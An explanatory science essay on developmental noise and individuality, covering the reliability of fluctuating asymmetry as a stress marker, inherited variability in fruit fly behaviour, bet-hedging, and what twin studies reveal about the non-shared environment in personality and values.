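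Many of the positive results came from people who knew which samples were supposed to be stressed. The differences are so small that a slight unconscious bias in placing the calipers could produce the expected result. Blind measurement, in which the measurer doesn't know where a sample came from, prevents this, and the effect has often disappeared when it was used. An earlier group had reported that a tropical butterfly had less symmetrical forewings at stressful forest edges. Kozlov (2024) could not confirm this in *Blind measurements did not confirm effects of forest fragmentation on fluctuating asymmetry*.

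Experiments on plants provide even stronger evidence, because the experimenters knew that the plants were under stress. In *Experimental Evidence Questions the Relationship between Stress and Fluctuating Asymmetry in Plants*, ecologists watered cucumbers, sweet peppers and beans with solutions of copper and nickel. This stunted the plants, but repeated blind measurements found no difference in leaf asymmetry between them and healthy controls. In *Leaf size is more sensitive than leaf fluctuating asymmetry*, Kozlov, Zverev and Zvereva (2022) removed leaves from birches to imitate insect damage. The trees grew smaller leaves but not less symmetrical ones, so leaf size was the better indicator of stress.

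Májeková, Springer and Ferenc (2024), in *Leaf fluctuating asymmetry is not a reliable indicator of stress*, combined their own blind measurements with a review of 51 studies. Asymmetry rose significantly in 39% of the review's 131 combinations of plant species and stress type. Chance alone would produce a few percent, so either stress does affect asymmetry in some plants or the literature is considerably biased. The blind results make bias a serious possibility, though they cover only a few species. Either way, asymmetry is of little practical use as an indicator of stress because it didn't rise significantly in most combinations.

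The evidence in humans is weaker. *A Pre-registered Meta-analysis Based on Three Empirical Studies* (Bushell, Heil and colleagues, 2021) found no association between infants' asymmetry and their prenatal exposure to cortisol, a stress hormone.

### Asymmetry, attractiveness and fitness

The most famous claims concern mating. Anders Pape Møller reported that female barn swallows prefer males with symmetrical tail feathers and that asymmetrical males are less likely to survive to the next year. Symmetry might then signal good genes or good health. In 1998, Møller and Randy Thornhill pooled results from many species, including humans, and reported an average correlation of −0.42 between asymmetry and attractiveness.

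Palmer (1999), in *Detecting Publication Bias in Meta-analyses*, recalculated the average from the same table and got about −0.23. Asymmetry would then account for less than 6% of the variation in attractiveness, and he thought even this was surely too high.

Palmer's reason was the pattern of results in Møller and Thornhill's table. Results from small studies should scatter more widely than those from large ones, but around the same average. Instead, the smaller studies found stronger effects, and among those with fewer than 20 subjects there were hardly any clearly nonsignificant results. This pattern would be expected if researchers did not submit disappointing small studies, or if journals rejected them. Møller and Thornhill had also excluded from their analysis the six of the 146 samples that most strongly contradicted the hypothesis. Palmer found the reasons for excluding four of them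 unconvincing.

Palmer looked separately at the work of Møller and Thornhill. In Møller's results, smaller samples went with stronger effects for sexual ornaments, where his theory predicted an effect, but not for ordinary body parts. Thornhill's results showed the same pattern for faces but not for skeletons. Palmer noted that selective reporting is common everywhere and needn't involve intent to deceive.

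Some of his own figures support the defenders. Leaving out everything Møller and Thornhill had contributed weakened the average effect only from −0.24 to −0.22, and it would take about 8,000 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall result nonsignificant. But far fewer would be enough if many of them found effects in the opposite direction. A highly significant effect can also be too small to matter much biologically.

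The defenders' better argument uses Whitlock's formula, which implies that if one animal's asymmetry is a poor measure of its stability, even a strong effect of stability on fitness would produce only a weak correlation between asymmetry and fitness. In 2011, Stefan Van Dongen and Steven Gangestad pooled 96 studies of humans, covering outcomes such as health, reproduction and attractiveness. The average correlation between asymmetry and worse outcomes was 0.18, or about 0.10 after correction for publication bias. After also correcting for the unreliability of asymmetry as a measure, they estimated that the correlation between underlying instability and worse outcomes was about 0.3, with a wide margin of error.

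The argument is sound, but the second correction triples the correlation along with any remaining bias. If the true correlation with asymmetry were 0.03 instead of 0.10, the corrected figure would be 0.1. A later reanalysis of the same studies with newer methods estimated the correlation at 0.08 to 0.15. It found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant, though it couldn't rule this out. It also estimated that a typical study had only a 28% chance of detecting an effect of the probable size. Detecting one reliably would take more than 500 people, and the typical sample was under 100.

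So asymmetry probably has a small real association with some human outcomes, but attractiveness, which made the idea famous, is one of the less convincing cases. Another meta-analysis from 2011 found stronger associations with physical attractiveness when the asymmetry was visible, which suggests that people may react to the asymmetry itself rather than to any hidden weakness it reveals. In the few studies with more than 100 participants, the effect was almost zero. *No evidence for an association between facial fluctuating asymmetry and vocal attractiveness* (Kordsmeyer, Thies and colleagues, 2020) tested a trait that listeners judge without seeing the face and found no association. *Is the human face a biomarker of health?* reviewed 21 articles on asymmetry and other facial features and found that the reported effects on health were often negligible, and otherwise weak to moderate.

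Asymmetry isn't always a defect, either. The flies with the most lopsided wiring in their dorsal cluster neurons were the ones that walked straightest.

### Noise that affects both sides alike

Subtracting left from right removes everything that the two sides share. This makes the method good at controlling for hidden differences in genes and food, but it also removes developmental noise that affects both sides alike. Suppose that, by chance, one of two cloned sisters makes less growth hormone and ends up with legs of 10.0 and 10.1 mm, while the other has legs of 12.0 and 11.9 mm. An asymmetry index would miss the difference of almost 2 mm between them because they are equally symmetrical. It would also miss the effects of accidents that happen before an embryo's left and right sides have separated.

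*Mother–Fetus Immune Cross-Talk Coordinates “Extrinsic”/“Intrinsic” Embryo Gene Expression Noise and Growth Stability* applies the approach of the two-color experiment on bacteria to paired traits. It divides a trait's variance into a part that both sides share and a part that differs between them. Fluctuating asymmetry measures only the second part, and the size of one part does not necessarily predict the size of the other. For example, the genitals of male fruit flies vary little in size when genes or food change, but they are unusually asymmetrical (*The Effect of Genetic and Environmental Variation on Genital Size* calls them "canalized but developmentally unstable").

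Asymmetry can also mismeasure developmental noise when the two sides influence each other. The crayfish biologists point out that nerves and circulating blood connect the left and right sides and may help to even them out, in which case asymmetry understates the noise. If the sides compete for the same nutrients, a chance event that helps one will hurt the other, and asymmetry overstates the noise.

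In a clone, a researcher can estimate how much variation the index misses. If all the noise arose independently on each side, the variance of $R - L$ would be $2V_D$ and the variance of the animals' averages, $(R + L)/2$, would be $V_D/2$, a quarter as large. If $R - L$ has a variance of 0.04 in a group of sisters, their averages should then have a variance of 0.01. If the averages actually have a variance of 0.25, the other 0.24 comes from something that affected both sides of each animal. That could be an early accident, a hormone, or a warmer corner of the tank, and comparing left with right can't distinguish between them.

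## How variable a genotype is can itself be inherited

Whether a fly tends to turn left or right is largely a matter of chance, but its genes affect how strong that tendency is likely to be. Two left-turning parents are no more likely than other parents to have left-turning offspring. Yet some inbred lines reliably produce more extreme turners than others, in both directions, so the amount of variation among flies is inherited.

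Suppose two hypothetical fly lines, A and B, both turn right 50% of the time on average, but the standard deviation among flies is 10 percentage points in line A and 20 in line B. If both follow a bell curve, about 5% of the flies in line A choose one direction at least 70% of the time, compared with about 32% in line B. If two flies from line B that turn right only 20% of the time mate, their offspring again average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same as the offspring of two line B flies with no preference.

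Geneticists usually look for genes by comparing averages, which would show no difference between A and B. The difference in variability still matters for any trait with a threshold, such as the extra toe in Wright's guinea pigs, because more animals cross the threshold in the more variable line.

### Turning bias in 159 lines of flies

*Behavioral idiosyncrasy reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability* (Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues, 2015) reports differences of this kind in real flies. Its preprint, *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability* (2014), describes the method. The team used 159 lines, each inbred for 20 generations, descended from wild flies caught at a farmers' market in Raleigh, North Carolina. They put each female alone in a Y-shaped maze and recorded her turns for two hours. They tested an average of 110 flies per line, about 17,500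 in all, and each fly made an average of 413 turns.

To measure a line's spread, the team found the median share of right turns, calculated how far each fly was from it, and took the median of those distances. A few extreme flies hardly affect this number. The team then pooled all the flies and drew thousands of random groups the size of each line to see how often chance would give a spread as unusual as the line's.

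The lines differed strongly in spread but not detectably in their averages. The F ratio, which is about 1 when groups differ only by chance, was 4.31 for the distances from the median and 0.88 for the averages. The team tested each line in several batches, and its spread did not change significantly between them, so the temperature or food in a particular batch is unlikely to explain the differences between lines.

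The team also mated two high-spread lines with each other and two low-spread lines with each other. First-generation hybrids of two inbred lines are nearly genetically identical, so differences among them are almost entirely non-genetic. The spread was wide among hybrids of the high-spread lines and narrow among hybrids of the low-spread lines, much as in their parents. Hybrids escape most of the weakening effects of inbreeding, so those effects can't easily explain the wide spread. But this test used only four of the 159 lines.

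Selective breeding provides further evidence. Lall (2025), in *Genetic and Evolutionary Basis of Behavioral Variability in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred flies for a wider spread of turning bias for 21 generations. The spread increased and the average stayed where it was. Lall's simulations had suggested choosing whole families instead of individual flies, because one fly's score is weak evidence of how widely her relatives are scattered. (One animal's asymmetry is a poor guide to its developmental stability for the same reason.)

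### The gene Ten-a

Ayroles and colleagues then searched about 1.9 million genetic variants for links to a wide or narrow spread. They listed 36 with p-values below 1 in 100,000. Chance alone would produce about 19, so the team used the list only to suggest candidates. Two were in *Ten-a*, a gene that helps growing neurons connect to the right partners. Without this gene, the central complex doesn't form properly, and Buchanan and colleagues had already linked that brain region to turning bias.

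Turning bias varied more among flies with no working copy of *Ten-a* than among flies with one working copy, but the average was the same. Flies missing a stretch of chromosome that included the gene gave the same result. The team also reduced the gene's activity for three-day periods at different points in development. Variability increased greatly when the period began on day 7, in the middle of the pupal stage, when *Ten-a* is normally most active and the central complex is forming.

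Quanta Magazine's *Animal Copies Reveal Roots of Individuality* describes an explanation suggested by Benjamin de Bivort, who led the work with Julien Ayroles. Suppose neurons connect only to partners of the same color. With one red, one yellow and one blue neuron on each side, they can pair up in only one way. If a change in *Ten-a* turned all six red, they could pair up in six ways, and the pairing would depend on chance.

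These experiments show that *Ten-a* can change the spread, but it may account for little of the difference between the 159 lines, because disabling a gene is a far more drastic change than the natural variants in those lines.

Ayroles told Medical Xpress' *From gene to phene* (2015) that high-spread lines are probably worse at buffering small disturbances during development. If so, the buffering must be specific to each trait. The team found that the lines also differed in spread for seven other traits, including activity, sleep and resistance to starvation, but a line that varied widely in one trait was usually no more variable in the others. The only exception was a link between turning bias and how regularly flies turned. These results weaken the case for using the asymmetry of a few body parts to measure an animal's general developmental stability.

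Genes also affect how long an individual's behavioral bias lasts. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, tested flies from ten of the inbred lines three times a week for three weeks. Individual biases persisted in every line but drifted over time. Lines differed in how varied the flies were at the start and in how fast their biases drifted, and the two differences were independent.

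### Serotonin and individuality in worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* reaches adulthood about two and a half days after hatching, so researchers can film its whole development. Rockefeller University's *Scientists shed light on biological roots of individuality* describes how Stern, Kirst and Bargmann did this in 2017 with isogenic worms, each in its own container. They recorded when each worm roamed in search of food and when it dwelled in one small area. Most worms followed nearly the same schedule, but a minority roamed unusually much or little at every stage of development.

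The team then compared populations that each differed from ordinary worms in a single gene affecting neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. Flavell, Oren-Suissa and Stern (2025) summarize the results in *Sources of behavioral variability in C. elegans*. Worms that could not make serotonin, or that lacked one of its receptors, were less consistent in their roaming from stage to stage. Mutations in three other genes (*npr-1*, *daf-7* and *tdc-1*) strengthened individual differences in roaming speed but did not change individuality in the time spent roaming. A single inherited change can therefore raise or lower individuality in a clone, and the effect depends on the behavior measured.

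Consistency over time differs from spread, because worms could vary widely at every stage but keep changing rank. Low serotonin also makes worms roam more on average, which complicates the comparison. Maloney (2021), in *Neuromodulation and Individuality*, points out that shifting an average can change the variation around it. For example, worms that already roam nearly all the time have little room to differ. This objection doesn't apply to *Ten-a*, which did not change the average.

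Flavell and colleagues report that worms without serotonin differed from one another less consistently. Rockefeller University's article overstates this finding by reporting that all the worms behaved the same way at the same time. In later experiments, a period of starvation early in life raised the consistency again. Serotonin does not always increase individuality. In fruit flies, less serotonin means stronger individual differences in preference for light but weaker ones in preference for odors.

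### Why a varied brood might do better

If genes affect how variable a genotype is, natural selection can act on that variability. Bet-hedging is the hypothesis that selection has sometimes favored genotypes with varied offspring, because some will suit whatever conditions come. The standard example is a desert plant whose seeds don't all sprout after the first rain. If a drought follows, the unsprouted seeds survive.

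The argument depends on populations growing by multiplication. Suppose cool and hot years are equally common. Sun-seeking flies triple in a cool year and fall to 30% of their number in a hot one. Shade-seeking flies halve in a cool year and double in a hot one. A mother with a varied brood produces equal numbers of both kinds, whichever kind she is herself.

| Brood | Cool year | Hot year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | 100 flies after ten years |
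|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sun-seeking | × 3 | × 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 59 |
| All shade-seeking | × 0.5 | × 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Half of each | × 1.75 | × 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.42 | about 3,300 |

The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two factors, and it gives the long-run growth per year. The sun-seeking brood has the best arithmetic mean, but it shrinks because one hot year more than cancels the gains of a cool one. The varied brood never has the best possible year or a disastrous one.

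If the preference were inherited, so that sun-seekers had only sun-seeking young, a population that started with 50 flies of each kind would number about 80 after ten years, instead of 3,300 when it is not inherited.

Variation isn't always better, though. If flies with an intermediate preference multiplied by 1.5 in both kinds of year, a brood of only these flies would do better than the mixture. In simulations by Maloney and colleagues, having no variation was best when the environment changed only slightly, or so fast that the changes averaged out within a fly's life.

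### Light, shade and Boston weather

Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, applied this reasoning to real flies, all descended from one female caught in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They put 219 flies in half-lit, half-shaded tubes, shook them every ten minutes and recorded where they settled, 24 times per fly. On average the flies chose light 32% of the time. Lasting differences between flies accounted for an estimated 44% of the variance in their scores, and scores a day apart correlated at 0.71. The team also tested 41 flies on a gradient from 18°C to 30°C. Their preferred temperatures averaged 23.1°C, with a standard deviation of 1.4°C, and correlated at 0.48 between days.

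The team then simulated a breeding season in Boston, from April to October. Warmth makes flies develop faster but die sooner. In one version of the model, each fly had her mother's temperature preference, and in the other she got one at random from the range measured in the laboratory. When preferences were inherited, the cool spring favored warm-seeking flies, so they were common when the summer heat began to shorten their lives. Random preferences avoided this problem and produced a population about 2% larger by the end of the season. The advantage disappeared when the temperature was constant, and it shrank to about 0.2% with real weather and cloud cover from 2007 to 2010. An advantage of 0.2% a season would compound to 22% over a century, but it is small given how much the model simplifies.

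Bet-hedging requires that parents not pass on their own preference, and Kain and colleagues tested this in flies. Light-seeking and shade-seeking parents had offspring with the same average preference, and the estimated heritability was −0.026 (standard error 0.048). But the parents came from a line that the team had inbred for ten generations, which has little genetic variation left to pass on, so a result near zero was likely anyway. The finding that inbreeding did not narrow the spread of preferences is more informative. The team acknowledges that both preferences are partly heritable in outbred flies.

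### Strategy or tolerated noise

A simpler explanation is that development is imprecise and making it more precise would take more resources than it's worth. For example, to halve the proportional fluctuation in a protein's numbers, a cell has to make four times as many copies. If a fly with an unusual preference for shade leaves almost as many offspring as her sisters, selection for more precise development will be weak.

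Most of Kain and colleagues' evidence fits tolerated noise equally well. They showed that random preferences do better than inherited ones, but tolerated noise isn't inherited either, so this result doesn't help to choose between noise and strategy. They also compared different amounts of random variation, which is more relevant, and simulated populations did best with an intermediate amount. That favors bet-hedging, but only if the model is right about how temperature affects survival in the wild. The team had no measurements of birth rates or of deaths from other causes in the wild, and chose values that kept the population steady.

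The fly lines provide evidence on both sides. Some have a much narrower spread of turning bias than others, so the variation can be reduced. Since spread in one trait is mostly unrelated to spread in others, reducing it needn't require greater precision in every trait. However, all 159 lines came from one place with one climate, and they would probably be more alike in spread if selection there strongly favored a particular amount of variation. Lall's flies also became less successful at mating as their spread increased, so greater variation may have its own disadvantages. Bet-hedging seems plausible for temperature preference, where the benefit is easy to see, but it is harder to say what a population gains from having both left-turners and right-turners.

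One way to test whether the variation is bet-hedging or merely tolerated is to compare flies from different climates after raising them in the same laboratory. If it is bet-hedging, flies from places with cool springs and hot summers, such as Boston, should vary more than flies from the mild coast of central California. If it is merely tolerated, it should have no particular relationship to the weather. In a 2021 review, Maloney treats the comparisons made so far as support for bet-hedging, including one of light preference in wild-caught flies from several locations. But the few populations compared can differ in many ways besides climate.

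An experiment would be more convincing. De Bivort told Quanta Magazine that he hoped to put high-spread and low-spread strains into habitats with changing temperature or light and see which survive better. The experiment would need strains with the same average preference and a second set of habitats with constant conditions. If bet-hedging is right, the high-spread strains should survive better than the low-spread strains where conditions change and worse where they don't. If the variation is only tolerated noise, the high-spread strains should do no better in either habitat. In 2025, Lall still listed experiments of this kind as future work.

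## How much identical twins differ in personality and values

Researchers can't raise genetically identical people in identical conditions, so the evidence on people comes mostly from twins. Identical twins grow from one fertilized egg and have nearly the same DNA. Most also share a womb, a home and a school. But they still have different experiences, so the differences between them reflect both those experiences and developmental noise. Twin researchers use the term "non-shared environment" for everything other than genes that makes siblings raised together differ. Despite its name, it includes chance events inside the body, and usually measurement error as well.

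### Dividing up the variance with twins

A twin study compares identical pairs with fraternal pairs, who come from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The usual model divides the variance of a trait into a genetic part (A), a part due to the environment that twins share (C) and a non-shared part (E), which add up to one. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. The expected correlations are therefore

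$r_{identical} = A + C$

$r_{fraternal} = A/2 + C$

Solving these gives

$A = 2(r_{identical} - r_{fraternal})$

$C = 2r_{fraternal} - r_{identical}$

$E = 1 - r_{identical}$

The last formula uses only data from identical twins. In this model, only E can make identical twins differ, so E equals one minus their correlation.

In 2015, *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, by Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, pooled 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, from height to depression. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which implies 0.60 for genes (A), 0.04 for shared environment (C) and 0.36 for non-shared environment (E). The publications' own estimates averaged 0.49 for A and 0.17 for C, a difference that Polderman and colleagues attribute to how researchers choose a model for each trait. Those estimates still leave 0.34 for E, so disagreements about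 genes and upbringing hardly affect the non-shared part.

Test errors increase E, the proportion of variation that identical twins don't share, because an error in one twin's score has no counterpart in the other's and so lowers their correlation. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, for example, the scores of 12-year-old identical twins correlated at 0.69 for symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 0.28 for symptoms of depression. E is therefore 0.31 for ADHD and 0.72 for depression, but some of that gap may be due only to depression being harder to measure at that age.

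### From a correlation to a difference

Researchers correct for test error by dividing the twin correlation by the test's reliability, which is the correlation between two tests of the same people. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80. Error makes up 20% of the variance in scores, so even twins with identical traits would correlate at only 0.80. The corrected correlation is 0.45 / 0.80, or about 0.56. The non-shared part falls from 55% of the variance in scores to 44% of the variance in the trait itself.

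The correlation also shows how far apart twins typically are. If a trait has variance V, the difference between two strangers has a variance of 2V, and the difference between two twins has a variance of 2V(1 − r). The typical difference between twins, as a share of the difference between strangers, is therefore

$\sqrt{1 - r}$

With a correlation of 0.56, identical twins differ on average by √(1 − 0.56), or about two-thirds, as much as two people picked at random from the same population. If the trait follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, strangers differ by 11.3 points on average and these twins by 7.5. Because of the square root, even twins who correlate as highly as 0.75 still differ half as much as strangers.

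The correction for measurement error depends on when the retest takes place. After two weeks, most of the disagreement between tests is error, but after three years it also reflects real change. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports that teenagers' scores on particular values correlated at only 0.30 to 0.56 over three years. Someone who mistook a figure of 0.50 for the test's reliability would divide a twin correlation of 0.49 by it, get 0.98, and conclude that identical twins have the same values. Polderman and colleagues note that few twin papers report a retest correlation, so most published figures remain uncorrected.

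### Personality

For personality, the correlation in Polderman and colleagues' data is 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins. That puts the nonshared-environment component (E) at 0.53 and the shared-environment component (C) at about zero, so growing up in the same home seems to make people almost no more alike in personality. The result varies little between countries. *Heritability of Personality* (Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić, 2017) lists studies from countries including South Korea, Russia, Finland and Australia, with identical-twin correlations between 0.37 and 0.60.

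Across three studies of identical twins raised apart, the pooled correlation was 0.45. If a shared home mattered much, separated twins should be clearly less alike than twins raised together. But the three studies included only 177 pairs in total, and the largest found a correlation of 0.28.

Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality Genomics* that, by current consensus, genetic differences account for roughly 30–60% of the variation in personality, the non-shared environment for the other 40–70%, and the shared environment typically for none of it.

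Most of these figures come from self-ratings, which causes an error that retesting can't reveal. A twin who judges herself more harshly than her sister judges herself will probably do so again next month, and this will look like a lasting difference in personality. *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction* addresses this problem by using both relatives' self-ratings and another person's ratings of each relative. The correlations between parents and children, and between siblings, were about a third higher than usual. If identical-twin correlations rose by the same proportion, 0.47 would become 0.63, and twins would differ about 61% as much as strangers. Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate for personality, but may be slightly too high.

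### Values, morality and politics

Research on values usually relies on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle with opposing goals on opposite sides. Self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement), and openness to change is opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security). People answer questionnaires about how important each value is to them, and researchers usually score the answers relative to one another, because people who want more of one thing generally have to accept less of another.

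The first twin study of children's values was by Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*. They gave such a questionnaire to 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability, the genetic share of the variance, was 0.34 for conservation versus openness to change and 0.49 for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. The non-shared environment and error accounted for the rest, 66% and 51%. *Values in middle childhood*, a later twin study, treated the four groups of values separately and found similar or larger non-shared parts:

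| Values | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 29% | – | 71% |
| Self-enhancement | 47% | – | 53% |
| Conservation | 31% | – | 69% |
| Openness to change | – | 19% | 81% |

Young children probably answer questions about abstract goals less consistently than adults do, which would inflate the last column.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews the twin studies of values and discusses a possible discrepancy between their findings and research on how children learn values from the people around them.

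The next table compares values with other traits. The figures for conservatism come from a large Australian sample in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, and the others come from Polderman and colleagues. The last column is $\sqrt{1 - r}$, uncorrected for test error.

| Measure | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | E, including error | Difference as a share of that between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
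| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 30% |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 58% |
| Conservatism, women | 0.64 | – | 0.36 | 60% |
| Conservatism, men | 0.60 | – | 0.40 | 63% |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 71% |
| Personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 73% |

Identical twins differ about as much in social values as in personality, but the reasons for their similarity seem to differ. Fraternal twins are nearly as alike as identical twins in social values, which implies a shared-environment component (C) of about 0.33 and an additive genetic component (A) of only 0.16. The fraternal figure is uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that families pass on values through upbringing. Schermer, Feather and Zhu, in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, cite an average correlation of 0.44 between parents and sons across Schwartz's ten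 values. A parent and child share only half of the genes that vary, so if additive genetic effects alone produced this correlation, identical twins would have to correlate at about 0.88, far more than they do.

Identical twins are more alike in politics. If the conservatism scale had a reliability of 0.80, the correlations between twins, corrected for measurement error, would be 0.75 for men and 0.80 for women, and twins would differ about half as much as strangers. In another sample, signs of genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after age 20.

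*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compares right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and convention, with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Family members were more alike in authoritarianism than in social dominance orientation, partly because parents influenced their children's authoritarianism. Differences in social dominance orientation came mainly from circumstances particular to each person.

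There is less evidence on morality. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites research that found substantial heritability for altruism and for trust in other people. Identical twins correlate at 0.66 for conduct disorders, which involve persistent aggression and rule-breaking. This is higher than their correlation for social values, but conduct disorders concern behavior rather than stated values, and a person can value honesty and still behave badly.

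### Values that nearly everyone shares

All these correlations describe how people differ from the average of their population, so they can't measure anything that nearly everyone shares, such as caring about one's own children.

Suppose people rate the importance of their children's welfare on a 10-point scale, and the answers average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if identical twins' answers were completely uncorrelated, they would differ by only about 0.3 points on average. If ratings of tradition had a standard deviation of 2 and identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.49, the twins would differ by about 1.6 points on average. The twins would therefore agree far more closely about their children's welfare than about tradition, despite the higher correlation for tradition.

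Genes could be important for parental love even if its heritability were near zero. Bratko and colleagues point out that heritability describes a population, not any particular person. If everyone has the genes that make parents care about their children, those genes cause no differences between people, so they contribute nothing to heritability.

People also rank values in partly the same order. Most people in Schwartz's surveys put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. In the research on teenagers' values, the average correlation between a teenager's whole profile of 19 values at different times was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 when only the distinctive part of each profile was compared. By the same logic, the complete rankings of two identical twins should agree more closely than a twin correlation for any single value suggests, and so should the rankings of two strangers.

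Twin studies support the conclusion that people with the same genes and upbringing often differ in how they rank values that most people hold to some degree. Twin correlations can't measure how reliably human development produces those common values.

### The search for systematic causes

In 1976, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols published a book about 850 pairs of twins and concluded that environment accounts for at least half of the variation in personality but hardly makes twins alike. The psychologist Robert Plomin, who recounts this history in *Nonshared environment*, gave the influence that name with David Rowe in 1981. In 1987, Plomin and Denise Daniels asked what it consists of and considered candidates including birth order, differences in how parents treat their children, friends, teachers, accidents and illnesses.

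To show that parenting makes siblings different, for example, a researcher has to find that parents treat them differently and that the differences in treatment are correlated with differences in how the siblings turn out. The correlation also has to hold when the siblings' genes are equal, as they are in identical twins, because parents may be responding to children who were different from the start.

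Parents seem to treat identical twins differently. In the research on maternal warmth, ratings of how negatively a mother spoke about each 10-year-old twin correlated at only 0.31. But such differences have explained little about how twins turn out. Plomin reports that measured causes typically account for 1–2% of the variance. One of the largest studies, *Explaining the influence of non shared environment* (2022), followed about 4,000 pairs of twins from preschool to adulthood. Parents' ratings of many features of the twins' surroundings, taken together, predicted 0.2% of the non-shared variance in the behavior problems that the twins reported at 21. Studies tend to find stronger links when one parent rates both the parenting and the child, but these links tend to disappear when different people do the rating.

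Plomin and Daniels had foreseen this outcome. They suggested that the important causes might be unsystematic events that differ from person to person, and called this possibility the "gloomy prospect." In 2000 the psychologist Eric Turkheimer reviewed the early results and concluded that the gloomy prospect was true. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics*, a 2025 review, likewise reports that three decades of searching found almost nothing.

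That may be too pessimistic for values, because most of the research has been on behavior problems and mental illness. A friend or teacher might have a large effect on a child's politics even if they have little effect on her anxiety.

Researchers who still expect to find systematic causes have also asked the twins and their families why the twins differ. *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Role of the Environment* reviews interview studies of identical twins who differ in, for example, anxiety or school achievement. Families mentioned bullying, being placed in different ability groups, and in one case appendicitis that left a child constantly worried about pain. These explanations are plausible, but families give them after the fact, and almost any pair of children has had some different experiences that could explain a difference between them. The explanations also vary a great deal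 from family to family, as the gloomy prospect predicts. When Kenneth Kendler and a colleague interviewed pairs of adult twins in which only one twin had suffered major depression, only one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident.

The causes could also be systematic but individually tiny. Suppose 1,000 independent kinds of experience each explain 0.03% of the variance. Together they would explain 30%, but a study would need about 26,000 pairs of twins to have a good chance of detecting any particular one. Geneticists faced the same problem, and Schwaba and colleagues describe how genetic studies of personality found almost nothing until samples grew past 100,000 people. But geneticists could search a finite number of places where people's DNA differs, and nobody has a comparable list of experiences.

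### Chance in the developing brain

Other researchers doubt that most of the unidentified causes are experiences. In 1993, Peter Molenaar, Dorret Boomsma and Conor Dolan proposed that development amplifies its own small irregularities, creating a third source of differences besides genes and environment. Kevin Mitchell argues more specifically that genes specify rules for growing a brain, not its exact wiring, so two brains that follow the same rules will end up wired somewhat differently. On this view, much of the variation that twin researchers classify as environmental is already present at birth.

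Plomin moved toward this position in 2024, arguing that the non-shared environment is real but random, and that much of the randomness may arise inside the body. His main evidence is the research on clones, including the mollies that swam at different speeds on their first day of life. But he uses "random" to mean only unpredictable, and he includes the private ways two people experience the same event. His account would therefore cover a twin who happens to take a teacher's joke as an insult, which Mitchell's would not.

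The two accounts predict somewhat different patterns over time. Differences in early wiring should appear early and last, whereas the effects of passing experiences should come and go. Plomin cites a meta-analysis of personality and related traits in adults, in which non-shared influences correlated at about 0.50 over five years, and concludes that these influences contribute equally to stability and change.

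Test error could make the differences between twins look less stable than they are. In the worked example, 0.20 of the 0.55 in the non-shared part was error, which does not carry over from one test to another. Even permanent differences would then have a correlation of only 0.35 / 0.55, or 0.64. If the figure of 0.50 includes that much error, the real differences between twins would correlate at nearly 0.80 over five years, which would fit early wiring quite well, but also early experiences with lasting effects. In a study of depression diagnoses between ages 28 and 38, however, the non-shared environment contributed far more to change than to continuity, which is hard to explain by wiring alone.

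The evidence that chance differences in brain development affect human personality is still mostly indirect. It consists of strong evidence from animals and the failure to find other causes, a weakness shared by many experiments on clones. Nobody has traced a personality difference between human twins to a chance difference in their neurons, as Hassan's team did for the way flies walk. Because such variation is common in other species, it probably explains a substantial part of the variation attributed to the non-shared environment, but twin data can't show whether that part is a quarter or three-quarters.

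### Mutations that differ between twins

Identical twins might also differ because they are not quite genetically identical. A 2021 study of Icelandic twins by Jonsson and colleagues, which Plomin cites, found that the twins in a pair differ on average by about five mutations that arose in early development. *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis* reports that identical twins also have a median of 67.5 new mutations that were already present in the egg or sperm, but these can't make the twins differ because both inherit them.

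Five mutations are very unlikely to explain much of the difference in personality. Schwaba and colleagues describe personality as depending on many thousands of genetic variants, each with a minuscule effect, and unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA. Most mutations also fall outside the parts of DNA that specify proteins. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins*, which covers 30 healthy Japanese pairs, reports that mutations were less frequent inside those parts than outside. A mutation in an important gene could make a large difference in a rare pair, but rare cases add little to the variance across a population.

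Cells keep acquiring mutations as the brain grows, and Plomin cites evidence that certain mutations are more common in the brains of people with autism. But a mutation that arises late affects only a few cells. Researchers have compared identical twins' mutations, mostly in blood, to explain why only one twin has a psychiatric disorder, but with limited success.

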